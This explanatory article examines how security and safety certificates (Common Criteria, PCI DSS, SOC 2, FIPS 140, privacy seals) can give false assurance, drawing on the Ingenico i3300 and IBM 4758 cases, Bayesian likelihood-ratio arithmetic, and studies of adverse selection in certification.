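# False assurance from security and safety certificates based on immature tests

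## What a security or safety certificate claims, and what false assurance is

A certificate is a statement by a tester or an authority that something met a stated standard. It can cover a product such as a card terminal or an infusion pump, a firm's way of handling data, or a whole computer system. The buyers, insurers, regulators, judges and ordinary users who act on the statement are called relying parties. Almost none of them did the test, and few could, so they rely on the assessor, the person or firm whose test or audit the certificate is based on.

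False assurance is the part of a relying party's confidence that comes from the certificate but that the test cannot support. It can occur even when the product is good. If a sound terminal passes a worthless test, the buyer trusts it for a bad reason and will be just as confident in the next one that passes. The word "compliance" adds to the confusion because it means only that a firm or product meets the written requirements of a standard, which may not make it secure or safe.

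Four regimes show how much certificates differ.

- The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a list of requirements for organizations that store, process or transmit card data. According to Risk Ledger, a supplier-risk company, most answer a questionnaire about themselves while larger ones need a fuller Report on Compliance, and either way they show partners a short Attestation of Compliance.
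- Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products, from smart cards to firewalls. The vendor states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a government body grants the certificate.
- A SOC 2 report (the letters stand for System and Organization Controls) covers the controls that a service firm, such as a cloud provider, keeps over its customers' data. Certified public accountants (CPAs) examine those controls under the standards of their American institute, the AICPA, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains.
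- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US law, is the usual route to the American market for medical devices of moderate risk. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and the agency clears it.

### One certificate, from the standard to the courtroom

The Ingenico i3300 is a shop terminal on which customers type their card PIN. Its vendor advertised it as having passed Common Criteria evaluation, and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, investigated what that claim meant. The Common Criteria requirements for such terminals say that the terminal must detect a tapping device "with a high probability", or respond so that its security policy still holds. But to tap the i3300, an attacker only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a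 line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the tapping device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on this model before the researchers published theirs.

Information is lost at every step between the standard and the people who rely on the certificate. The drafters of the standard have a threat in mind, but the clause they write doesn't on its own specify how high a probability is high enough or which attacks a laboratory must try. The laboratory knows which attacks it tried and for how long, but the certificate doesn't record this. CCLab's *From Standards to Trust* (2025), a testing laboratory's own account of the process, describes evaluation as iterative, which means the developer can fix problems as the laboratory finds them. A product that failed five times before it passed can therefore end up with the same certificate as one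 that passed at once.

The laboratory's report should then have gone to a government body to review and decide on, but this never happened for the i3300. A licensed laboratory evaluated the terminal under a scheme run by APACS, then the representative body of the British banks. The scheme followed the Common Criteria model but involved no certifying authority. APACS called approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors still claimed certification. Relying parties therefore lost a second review of the evidence and could not easily tell that it was missing. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out the laboratory's name and were refused the report when they asked for it, although both should be public under Common Criteria.

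Finally, the bank passes the certificate on to whoever bears the cost of fraud. When customers dispute a transaction, banks sometimes accuse them of lying or of being careless with the PIN. Murdoch and colleagues, who have worked on such disputes, report that banks ask courts and adjudicators to treat certification as evidence for the bank's version, often without disclosing the reports behind it. Without those reports, the judge has little more to go on than the word "certified", and the customer's expert has nothing to examine.

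Other regimes disclose more detail, or have better reasons for withholding it. A SOC 2 report is detailed, though only specified parties who know enough about the system may use it. For card data, Adyen's *What are the accepted PCI documents?* instructs merchants to send only the summary attestation and to keep the detailed Report on Compliance confidential, even from Adyen, which processes their payments. The full report describes the merchant's internal infrastructure, which could help an attacker.

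### Who issues what

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the standard vocabulary, which classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the provider of the thing being assessed, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party.

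| Kind | Who issues it | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A third party | A product, process, system or person meets stated requirements |
| Attestation | For ISO, anyone who formally states that something meets requirements; in American accounting, a CPA firm | The requirements are met, or an opinion on them |
| Clearance | A government agency, such as the FDA | The product may go on sale |
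| Self-assessment | The firm or seller itself | The firm's own account of how it meets the standard |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, with authority from government, contracts or market acceptance, among other sources | A laboratory or certifier is fit to assess others |

In ISO's scheme, attestation is the general term and certification is attestation by a third party, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) puts it. ISO's definition of attestation, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, comes with a note that the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Accreditation is one level up and concerns the laboratory's fitness to test, so an accredited laboratory can still be wrong about a particular terminal.

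People often mix these up. Firms call themselves "SOC 2 certified", although a SOC 2 report is not a certification, according to a Journal of Accountancy podcast. Vendors of SOC software promise "compliance", a term that SOC 2 examinations never use. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Beware of PCI DSS Compliance Certificates* warns that the council issues no certificates or logos, and that only its official forms count as evidence.

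An Attestation of Compliance, the official form, indicates that a firm has completed the appropriate Report on Compliance or Self-Assessment Questionnaire (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). It can therefore be based on either an assessor's inspection or the firm's answers about itself. The inspection may also be in-house, since the card standard allows an Internal Security Assessor from the firm's own staff to do it. For top-tier merchants and service providers, Adyen accepts only attestations also signed by an outside Qualified Security Assessor.

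### When a test is immature

A test is immature when nobody has established its error rates, its repeatability and its relation to real harm. Such a test may turn out to be excellent, but a relying party has no grounds for assuming so until somebody checks.

1. Does the test give the same result twice? Send the same terminal back to the same laboratory, then to another one, and see whether the verdicts agree.
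2. Does it find the faults it looks for? Answering this takes validation, which means trying the test on cases whose true state somebody already knows, such as terminals with planted faults. The share of inadequate systems that pass is the false-pass rate. If a laboratory passes 6 of 20 doctored terminals, the rate looks like 30%, though with so few cases the true figure could lie anywhere from about 12% to 54%.
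3. Do those faults predict harm? A test can be superb at finding things that no attacker ever uses.

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Any two assessors checking whether a firm has a written password policy will agree, and a missing policy is hard to overlook, but firms with the policy may suffer just as many break-ins as firms without it. When a skilled team tries to break into the firm, its findings plainly matter, but another team might have found something else.

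In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the forensic methods that experts present in court. According to Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics*, the council's criterion was that several groups must have tested a method under conditions suited to its use, and that their studies must show it is repeatable and reproducible and give valid estimates of its accuracy. The criterion does not cover future harm, which hardly matters for a fingerprint comparison because the examiner only has to be right about whose finger it was. A security certificate, however, is about what will happen once the product is in use.

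The terminal case is limited evidence about the false-pass rate. Murdoch and colleagues showed that numerous terminals on the market had exploitable flaws, and that at least one of these came with a claim that it had passed evaluation. Calculating the rate also requires knowing how many inadequate terminals the laboratories rejected, and those terminals do not reach the shops where researchers could count them.

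### Four sources of false assurance

A relying party can believe too much for four quite different reasons, and what cures one will not cure another.

The test may miss faults. This seems to have happened with the i3300, but because the report is withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory looked for a tapping route and failed to find it, or barely looked. The first would be a weak test and the second a lenient assessor, but the buyer receives the same certificate in either case.

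A test may cover fewer systems, threats and properties, or a shorter period, than readers think. For example, banks kept cryptographic keys in IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant computer card certified at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Its physical protections included tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluators did not examine the IBM software that ran on the card and enforced the rules banks cared about. One rule was that nobody should be able to extract a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit key, because an attacker can find a 56-bit key by trying every possible one.

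Murdoch and colleagues describe an attack that leaves the card's epoxy untouched. The attacker has the card generate two 56-bit keys and finds each by brute force, which took two days in 2001. The attacker then joins them as the left and right halves of a 112-bit key, which the card accepts as a strong one because its software does not bind the halves of a key together. The card will now export its other 112-bit keys encrypted under this key, and the attacker can decrypt them all. The attack takes two searches through 2^56 possibilities each, instead of the search through 2^112 that the key's length suggests.

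The same paper traces a broader problem of scope to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department by a task force under Willis Ware. Ware's group wanted certification of the design, then of each installation and the procedures around it, followed by periodic recertification. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover the design, so the testing behind a terminal's certificate doesn't cover a shop that installs it carelessly.

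An assessor may be lenient or dishonest. Under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business, and as of 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. There are similar concerns about SOC 2. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, those who inspect accounting firms are advised to compare several engagements, often about five, because identical risk assessments and sample sizes across different clients are a sign that the firm did not fit its testing to the client. In the extreme case, an assessment could be invented outright. In March 2026 an anonymous post accused Delve, a compliance start-up, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they were compliant. The American Bazaar reported that Delve called the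 post misleading and inaccurate.

The system may have changed since the test. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says readers of a SOC 2 report should ask about new infrastructure, a new security team and new vendors. Attackers also change, even when the product does not. Certifications of PIN terminals expire, but Murdoch and colleagues note that the manufacturer has probably discontinued the model by then. They propose that an advance in criminal capability should also trigger recertification.

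### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have argued for half a century about a related problem, the "expectation gap". *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the accountants' professional body ACCA, traces the term to Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. In 1974 he wrote of the difference between the performance accountants expect and the performance users of financial statements expect. ACCA divides the gap into three: a knowledge gap between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do, a performance gap between what auditors do and what the rules require, and an evolution gap between what the rules require and what the public wants.

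ACCA surveyed 11,000 people, 1,000 in each of 11 countries. Only 34% picked the right description of an auditor's role, with 48% in Greece and 25% in the UK. Guessing among the four descriptions would score about 25%. The wrong answers were close, though. One was that the auditor verifies that the accounts contain no material mistakes, when in fact the auditor gives an opinion on them. ACCA also reports that 55% believed existing auditing standards, if followed, would prevent company failure. But the statement respondents saw was looser, that there would be no company failures if auditors did their job as they should, and some who agreed may have been describing the job they wish auditors had. The survey is good evidence that the public is vague about audits, but weaker evidence of how far people over-trust them.

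ACCA concedes that some in the profession may have used public ignorance as an excuse to resist change. Certifiers face the same temptation, but telling customers they should have read the scope is a poor answer when they cannot get the report. Quick's review of the academic literature describes a division that is harder on the profession and counts deficient standards separately from deficient work. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a test whose error rate nobody knows. Even if the assessor follows a sensible standard exactly and the reader understands what the assessor did, a pass on such a test may still mean little.

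### The alternative to a weak certificate

A weak certificate can still be better than none. Without one, relying parties have little more than the seller's claims, whereas even a lax scheme makes the seller put those claims in writing and let someone else examine them. A shopkeeper cannot take a terminal apart, and if ten thousand shopkeepers each hired a laboratory, they would pay ten thousand times for the same answer. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* says that testing and certification play a fundamental role in building trust and enabling trade. BSI sells standards, so it has an interest in that view, but the point about cost doesn't depend on it.

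Testing can also improve the product, regardless of what the certificate conveys, because developers fix the problems the laboratory finds. Murdoch and colleagues propose reforming certification rather than abolishing it. They want public reports and better recertification, and they suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory and the level of the test when others must rely on the result.

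The harm a weak certificate does depends largely on what the relying party would have done without it. It does little harm to a shopkeeper who would have bought the payment terminal anyway. But it can do considerable harm when a court that would have asked the bank for its records and an expert witness accepts the word "certified" instead.

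## Working out how far a certificate should change a belief

A buyer is deciding whether to trust a software vendor with customer data. The buyer estimates a 60% chance that the vendor's security is adequate, based on experience with similar firms. The vendor then shows the buyer a certificate.

How much more confident the buyer should become depends on how often adequate vendors pass the test and how often inadequate ones do. Dividing the pass rate of adequate vendors by the false-pass rate gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then one multiplication:

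odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

Suppose a buyer thinks a vendor has a 60% chance of being adequate before seeing its certificate. That is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 95% of adequate vendors pass the test and the buyer assumes that 10% of inadequate ones do, the likelihood ratio is 9.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives new odds of 14.25, which is a probability of 93%. But if 80% of inadequate vendors actually pass, the likelihood ratio is only 1.19, the new odds are 1.78 and the probability is 64%. The false assurance is the difference between the two probabilities, 29 percentage points.

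Counting vendors gives the same result. Of 100 such vendors, 60 are adequate, and 57 of those pass. The other 40 are inadequate, and 32 of them pass. So 57 of the 89 certificate holders, or 64%, are adequate.

| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 83% |
| Unknown, anywhere from 10% to 95% | 1.8 | 73% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 64% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 60% |

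The likelihood ratio here depends almost entirely on the false-pass rate. Even if every adequate vendor passed, the lenient test's ratio would rise only from 1.19 to 1.25. Forensic scientists face a similar situation with DNA evidence. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues point out in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* that a laboratory will normally report a match if the suspect left the stain, so the argument is about how often it would report one if somebody else did.

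### When nobody knows the false-pass rate

With an immature test, the buyer doesn't know the false-pass rate to put into the formula. Suppose the buyer thinks it could be anything from 10% to 95%, with every value equally likely. The buyer's estimate of the chance that an inadequate vendor would pass is then the average, 52.5%. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.81, and a pass supports a belief of about 73% that the vendor is adequate.

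Averaging the likelihood ratios instead gives 2.5 and a belief of 79%. Both are too high, because the few very low false-pass rates produce very high ratios that dominate the average.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the value of a pass only if it raises the average rate. If the rate were equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, the average would still be 10% and the belief would still be 93%. But a low rate has more room to be higher than to be lower. An assumed rate of 10% can be too high by at most 10 points, but too low by as much as 90. Accounting for uncertainty therefore nearly always raises the average and lowers the value of the pass.

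Forensic scientists disagree about whether to give a court a range for the likelihood ratio. Taroni and colleagues argue for a single number. In their view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which could be revealed by their choices between bets, and nobody can hold two degrees of belief in the same thing at once. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply in the same journal, accepts the likelihood ratio as the best framework but disagrees on this point.

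A buyer who has to sign or refuse today needs only one number, because only the average false-pass rate affects the answer. The range matters when the buyer can still find out more. Suppose this test, like the laboratory with the doctored terminals, had let through 6 of 20 cases with planted faults. The buyer's belief after a pass would then be about 83%, ten percentage points higher than without the trial, though it could be anywhere from 73% to 92% because the trial was so small.

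### Whether to sign

If a contract with an adequate vendor is worth $100,000 to the buyer and one with an inadequate vendor costs $400,000, signing pays on average only if the chance that the vendor is adequate is above 80%. At 80%, four gains of $100,000 exactly cover each loss of $400,000. Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above a threshold.

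The certificate raises the buyer's confidence from 60%, which is too low to sign, to 93%. The buyer signs, expecting to gain about $67,000. The buyer's confidence should have been 64%, at which signing loses $80,000 on average. A buyer who allowed for not knowing the false-pass rate would have reached only 73% and refused to sign.

According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a medical test is useful only if the result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result determine the range of prior beliefs within which a test can change a decision. If the vendor test has a 10% false-pass rate, the result can change the decision of any buyer who starts between 30% and 99%. With an 80% false-pass rate, it can change the decision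 only of buyers who start between 77% and 94%, so the buyer at 60% should not act on that certificate alone.

The loss is larger if the certificate also replaces the buyer's own checks. Suppose an inspection would cost the buyer $10,000 and would pass 90% of adequate vendors and 20% of inadequate ones. The table shows the average result per vendor considered when the certificate's false-pass rate is actually 80%.

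| What the buyer does | Average result per vendor |
|---|---|
| Signs with nobody | $0 |
| Signs with every vendor that has the certificate | −$71,000 |
| Inspects every vendor and signs with those that pass | +$12,000 |
| Inspects only certified vendors and signs with those that pass | +$17,000 |

Skipping the inspection because of the certificate costs the buyer $83,000 per vendor. But using the same certificate as a filter before the inspection is worth about $5,000, because it removes 8 of the 40 inadequate vendors and saves the cost of inspecting them. This assumes that inadequate vendors that pass the test are no more likely than other inadequate vendors to pass the inspection.

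A buyer can calculate how high a test's false-pass rate must be before its certificate does more harm than good. For each vendor considered, signing with certified vendors gains $57,000 on average from adequate vendors and loses $160,000 times the false-pass rate from inadequate ones. The gain and loss are equal at a false-pass rate of 36%, so above that rate the certificate leaves a buyer who would otherwise have signed with nobody worse off. If the certificate replaces the inspection, which would have earned $12,000 per vendor considered, the limit falls to 28%.

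The result is different for a buyer who starts at 90%, which is already above the threshold for signing. A pass changes nothing, but a failure lowers the belief to 69% and prevents the deal. Refusing vendors that fail loses $4,500 from good contracts but avoids $8,000 in losses from bad ones, so even this lenient test leaves the buyer $3,500 better off per vendor. Seeing a weak certificate can't harm a buyer who knows the true pass rates, since they can ignore it, but it can harm a buyer who overestimates it.

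### Which firms seek the seal

So far we have assumed that every vendor takes the test, but vendors choose whether to apply. Weaker vendors may have more reason to, since a firm with a good reputation can do without a certificate. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where people who expect to live long are the most eager to buy annuities.

Suppose 30% of adequate vendors and 60% of inadequate ones apply. With the lenient test, 28.5% of all adequate vendors and 48% of all inadequate ones end up with the certificate. The likelihood ratio is now 0.59, so the certificate should lower the buyer's belief that the vendor is adequate from 60% to 47%. With a strict test that has a false-pass rate of 10%, the same pattern of applications still raises that belief to 88%.

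Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether this happened with the privacy seals that websites display. The best known came from TRUSTe, a company that charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the sites' own accounts of their practices. For an independent measure of which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

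The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 without one (2.5%). These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less.

Certified sites may have failed SiteAdvisor's checks more often because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect was about half as large but still statistically significant. The effect also remained when he controlled for traffic and type of site.

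A rival seal from BBBOnLine, whose parent organization examined applicants more closely, did better, with 3 of its 287 sites (1%) untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant, and among the more complicated sites the estimate was in the opposite direction. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study, and it later closed to new applicants.

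TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. The objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict how much email a site sent or what its software did. Edelman answered that users take such a seal as a general sign of good business practice. If they do, he was partly measuring the gap between what the seal covered and what users thought it covered, and a better test of the same scope would not have closed that gap.

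TRUSTe also called its process rigorous because 12% of applicants did not earn certification. That figure is not evidence of a low false-pass rate, because in the vendor example, the test that passes 80% of inadequate vendors still fails 11% of all vendors.

Edelman's counts cannot separate the effect of which sites applied from the effect of which sites were certified. That distinction matters to someone trying to repair the scheme, though not to a visitor to the site. Listokin's *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (2015) came closer to separating the two by following popular sites from 2007 to 2015 and matching certified sites to others with similar traffic and in similar industries. Certified sites appeared to score better on an index of trustworthiness, but among the 500 busiest sites the difference had disappeared by 2015. Sites that gained the seal after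 2007 became almost 5% less likely to rate as trustworthy than their matches, while sites certified throughout showed no such effect. Listokin also found that the available measures of privacy barely agree with one another, so the evidence that certification itself makes sites worse is weak.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe paid $200,000, and its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases. The lapses cannot explain Edelman's main result, which concerns sites certified by January 2006.

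If users knew how little such a seal was worth, they would ignore it and websites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survives because some users are naive, or learn slowly and judge the seal by the respectable firms that carried it first. His historical figures fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, against 3.4% of the 1,554 on its full list in January 2006, though he had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior. Theoretical models often assume better-informed buyers. In the model of *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), buyers use Bayes' rule to allow for the test's errors, which real buyers can't do if nobody has measured those errors.

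### Two certificates from one test

Vendors often display several badges. Suppose the vendor in the example also has an "approved supplier" badge from a large customer that gives it to anyone who shows the certificate. Any vendor that passed the test can get this badge, adequate or not, so once the certificate has been counted, the badge has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the belief further.

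A buyer who doesn't know the false-pass rate should still be 73% confident. The badge contains no new information, but if the buyer treats it as a second test and multiplies the odds by 1.81 again, the result is 83%. That is above the 80% threshold, so the buyer signs.

People make this mistake even when they know where their information came from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. In one task, four computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first estimate, 12, and then the average of 12 with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. This second group could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, and they had answered control questions showing that they understood the setup. Anyone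 who averaged the four figures they saw would count the 12 several times and guess about 9.9. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, and the groups differed significantly in nine of ten tasks.

Tripling the stakes did not change the bias, but when participants' attention was drawn to the problem by having them work with both kinds of information, the vast majority got it right. The mistake also nearly disappeared when there were only two computers. A relying party can similarly check which test report each certificate is based on, and remove duplicates before doing any arithmetic.

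Passes from two laboratories that separately run the same unvalidated method are harder to assess. The second pass adds some evidence, because a faulty product that passed at the first laboratory by luck might fail at the second. But if the method is lenient, it is lenient at both. When the false-pass rate is unknown but the same for the two laboratories, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1.8, which brings the buyer's belief to 80%, right at the threshold. Even this overstates the evidence, since both laboratories will always miss the kinds of fault that the method doesn't look for.

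Different methods can also fail together. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled a safety system supported by a run of tests without failures and a formal proof that the software meets its specification. If each alone justifies 90% confidence, the two together justify 99% only if their 10% doubts are independent. They are linked because, if the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing and the testers are more likely to be wrong about which outputs count as correct. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of its previous level, whereas independence would have cut it to a tenth. Under some assumptions, adding a second line of evidence that was entirely favorable lowered confidence overall.

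When a buyer needs every certified property to hold, each additional property lowers the chance that they all do. For example, a buyer who is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system is safe from misuse in cyberattacks, in which the claims are independent and must all be true. The paper conjectures that reaching the confidence each claim needs would be very difficult, though several different arguments for the same claim might help.

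## Reading a Common Criteria certificate

The calculations so far have used the word "adequate" without examining what it means. Under Common Criteria, the vendor must state in a public document what its product protects and against whom. A buyer can therefore check what the product was evaluated against before judging how much assurance the certificate provides.

The certificate itself gives little more than the product's name and level, and the useful information is in the documents behind it. A good example is the certificate that Microsoft obtained for Windows 2000 in October 2002, because specialists argued publicly about what it meant. The details below come from NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, is the American certifying body. A buyer should read the parts in this order:

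1. The target of evaluation is the exact product that the laboratory examined. Here it was three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. Anyone who has since installed other updates is running something the laboratory never saw.
2. The security target is the vendor's specification of that product, including the threats it addresses and the conditions it depends on. Windows 2000 depended on a network in which one management controlled every machine, and on premises that kept unauthorized people away from the hardware.
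3. A protection profile is a template of requirements for one type of product, such as a smart card. Vendors can adopt one or write their own claims. Anyone can propose a profile, and some are poor. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, cite one for cash machines whose drafters had "elected not to include any security policy".
4. The functional requirements list what the product must do, such as identifying users before they can do anything else. The assurance requirements list the work that the developer and the laboratory must do to show that these functions operate properly, such as documenting the design, testing it and searching for vulnerabilities.
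5. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, is a standard bundle of assurance requirements.
6. The certification report is the certifying body's summary of what the laboratory did and found. The one for Windows 2000 includes a notice that it is not an endorsement by the US government and carries no warranty.
7. Maintenance reports cover later changes that are small enough not to need a new evaluation.

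The laboratory's own test plan for Windows 2000 was proprietary. Laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot repeat an evaluation to see whether it gives the same verdict.

### What the level measures

The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the vendor's claims. From EAL2 upward, the product must also resist an attacker of a given strength, or "attack potential". Common Criteria (2022) defines the seven levels:

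| Level | Name | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None specified; the laboratory looks for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
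| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

A higher level does not always mean a stronger attacker. EAL3 requires more complete testing than EAL2 and a check on the developer's working environment, but the product faces the same attacker. Below EAL4, the laboratory does not have to look at any source code, and at EAL4 it analyzes only part of it. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that is likely to be affordable for an existing product line.

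Vendors can add requirements to a level, which they usually mark with a plus sign. The added requirement may be unrelated to attacks. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 with the addition of "systematic flaw remediation", a procedure for dealing with flaws found later.

A Common Criteria evaluation covers only the claims in the security target. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write software that very reliably paints the screen red and get it through an EAL4 evaluation. A customer who looked only at the level would not learn that the software paints the wrong color.

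### Windows 2000 on a friendly network

Microsoft (2002) called its Windows certificate a milestone and credited the laboratory with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Jonathan Shapiro, who studied operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, called the same result a rigorous government certification that Windows security was inadequate.

Shapiro's main evidence was the protection profile that Microsoft had used. It assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and is meant to stop only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It excludes determined, well-funded attackers and does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. He therefore advised against connecting the computer to the internet, using it for email, or installing software from anyone the user did not trust completely.

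The advice about the internet follows from the conditions in the NIAP report, since no single management controls every machine on the internet. But Shapiro's warning that any hostile employee would defeat the system is overstated. The report assumes that ordinary users may try to bypass the controls, and only the administrators have to be trustworthy. The evaluation therefore gives some assurance against an employee who tries to open a colleague's files. It gives less against a skilled one, because EAL4 products had to resist only attackers with "low attack potential". *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) quotes this requirement from the evaluation manual of the time.

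Jarvis also corrected Shapiro's claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The manual told evaluators to read a sample of the code and to keep sampling if they found cause for concern. Microsoft exaggerated in the other direction with the word "exhaustive". The testing section of the NIAP report states that the laboratory ran the developer's automated tests on five configurations and added its own, but gives no figure for how much code the laboratory read.

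The two critics agreed that the level is useless to anyone who has not compared the security target with their own needs. Jarvis thought the framework was not at fault for people comparing products by level alone. But even a buyer who opened the protection profile would have found it recommended for settings with a "moderate level of risk", which few people would take to exclude the internet. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, attributed such wording to "grade inflation" by specialists who feared that assurance would seem impossibly difficult.

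### Terminals that no authority had certified

Unlike Windows 2000, the Ingenico i3300, the payment terminal that could be defeated with a paperclip, had no certificate. It had only a laboratory's evaluation and its vendor's claim.

Drimer and colleagues, who carried out the original attack, bought the i3300 and another widely used model online for under $20 each. Both had also passed an evaluation by Visa. Among other options, a terminal could pass if planting a PIN-stealing device would cost more than $25,000 or take more than ten hours. With some practice, the researchers could plant one in minutes, using a paperclip on one model and a needle on the other.

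In November 2007 they asked the organizations involved to explain. APACS denied that the evaluation was defective and said it knew of no credible, widely recognized evaluation method whose reports were published, although Common Criteria reports are. GCHQ, the British authority for Common Criteria, had not overseen the i3300's evaluation and said it would object only if somebody falsely called a product "certified".

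A buyer could have discovered this by checking the official Common Criteria portal, which listed no PIN terminals in February 2008. Confusingly, the portal's page of certified products was titled "List of evaluated products".

Products that had skipped a trusted scheme's government review were carrying its name. But even full certification might not have made the terminals secure. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the protection profile, because a criminal could slip a thin circuit board into the card slot and read the data there. They had not built such a board. If they are right, no terminal of this kind was adequate, and every evaluation that passed one against that profile was wrong.

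### A certified part in an uncertified system

The IBM 4758 had a genuine certificate, but the banks relied on the card together with IBM's uncertified software. This is common because certification is expensive, and Murdoch and colleagues point out that vendors are under pressure to certify whichever part is most convenient.

The Ware Report warned in 1970 about combining certified and uncertified parts. It said that tests might not be able to show that the boundary between them would hold, and it advised more caution for more sensitive data. Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was still no general technique for reasoning about a system whose parts deserve different amounts of trust.

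Ware's group wanted certification of the installation as well as the design. Inspectors would go where the product is in use and check that the safeguards are present and working in the installed equipment and on its communication links, and that the organization's procedures and management support them.

Common Criteria has no such step, so it is in effect left to the buyer to check the conditions in a security target. A buyer of Windows 2000 would need to find out who controls each machine on the network and who has physical access to it. A buyer of the 4758 would first need to find out which software runs on the card and who has tested it.

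### Vulnerabilities across all certified products

These cases involve only a handful of the thousands of certificates issued. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal. Their software extracted product names, levels and requirements from the documents and searched for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of security flaws. It recorded a match if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough.

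Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. This figure is the precision, which doesn't measure how many real matches the software missed. The software found a product record for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total.

Among active certificates, 5% had at least one known vulnerability, as did 7% of archived ones. These rates are probably too low, because most products had no matching record in a vulnerability database. About half of the certificates with a matching record had a vulnerability, but that rate is probably too high, because products are often added to such a database after somebody finds a flaw in them. Of the vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as programs writing beyond the memory set aside for them, were similar to those in open-source software.

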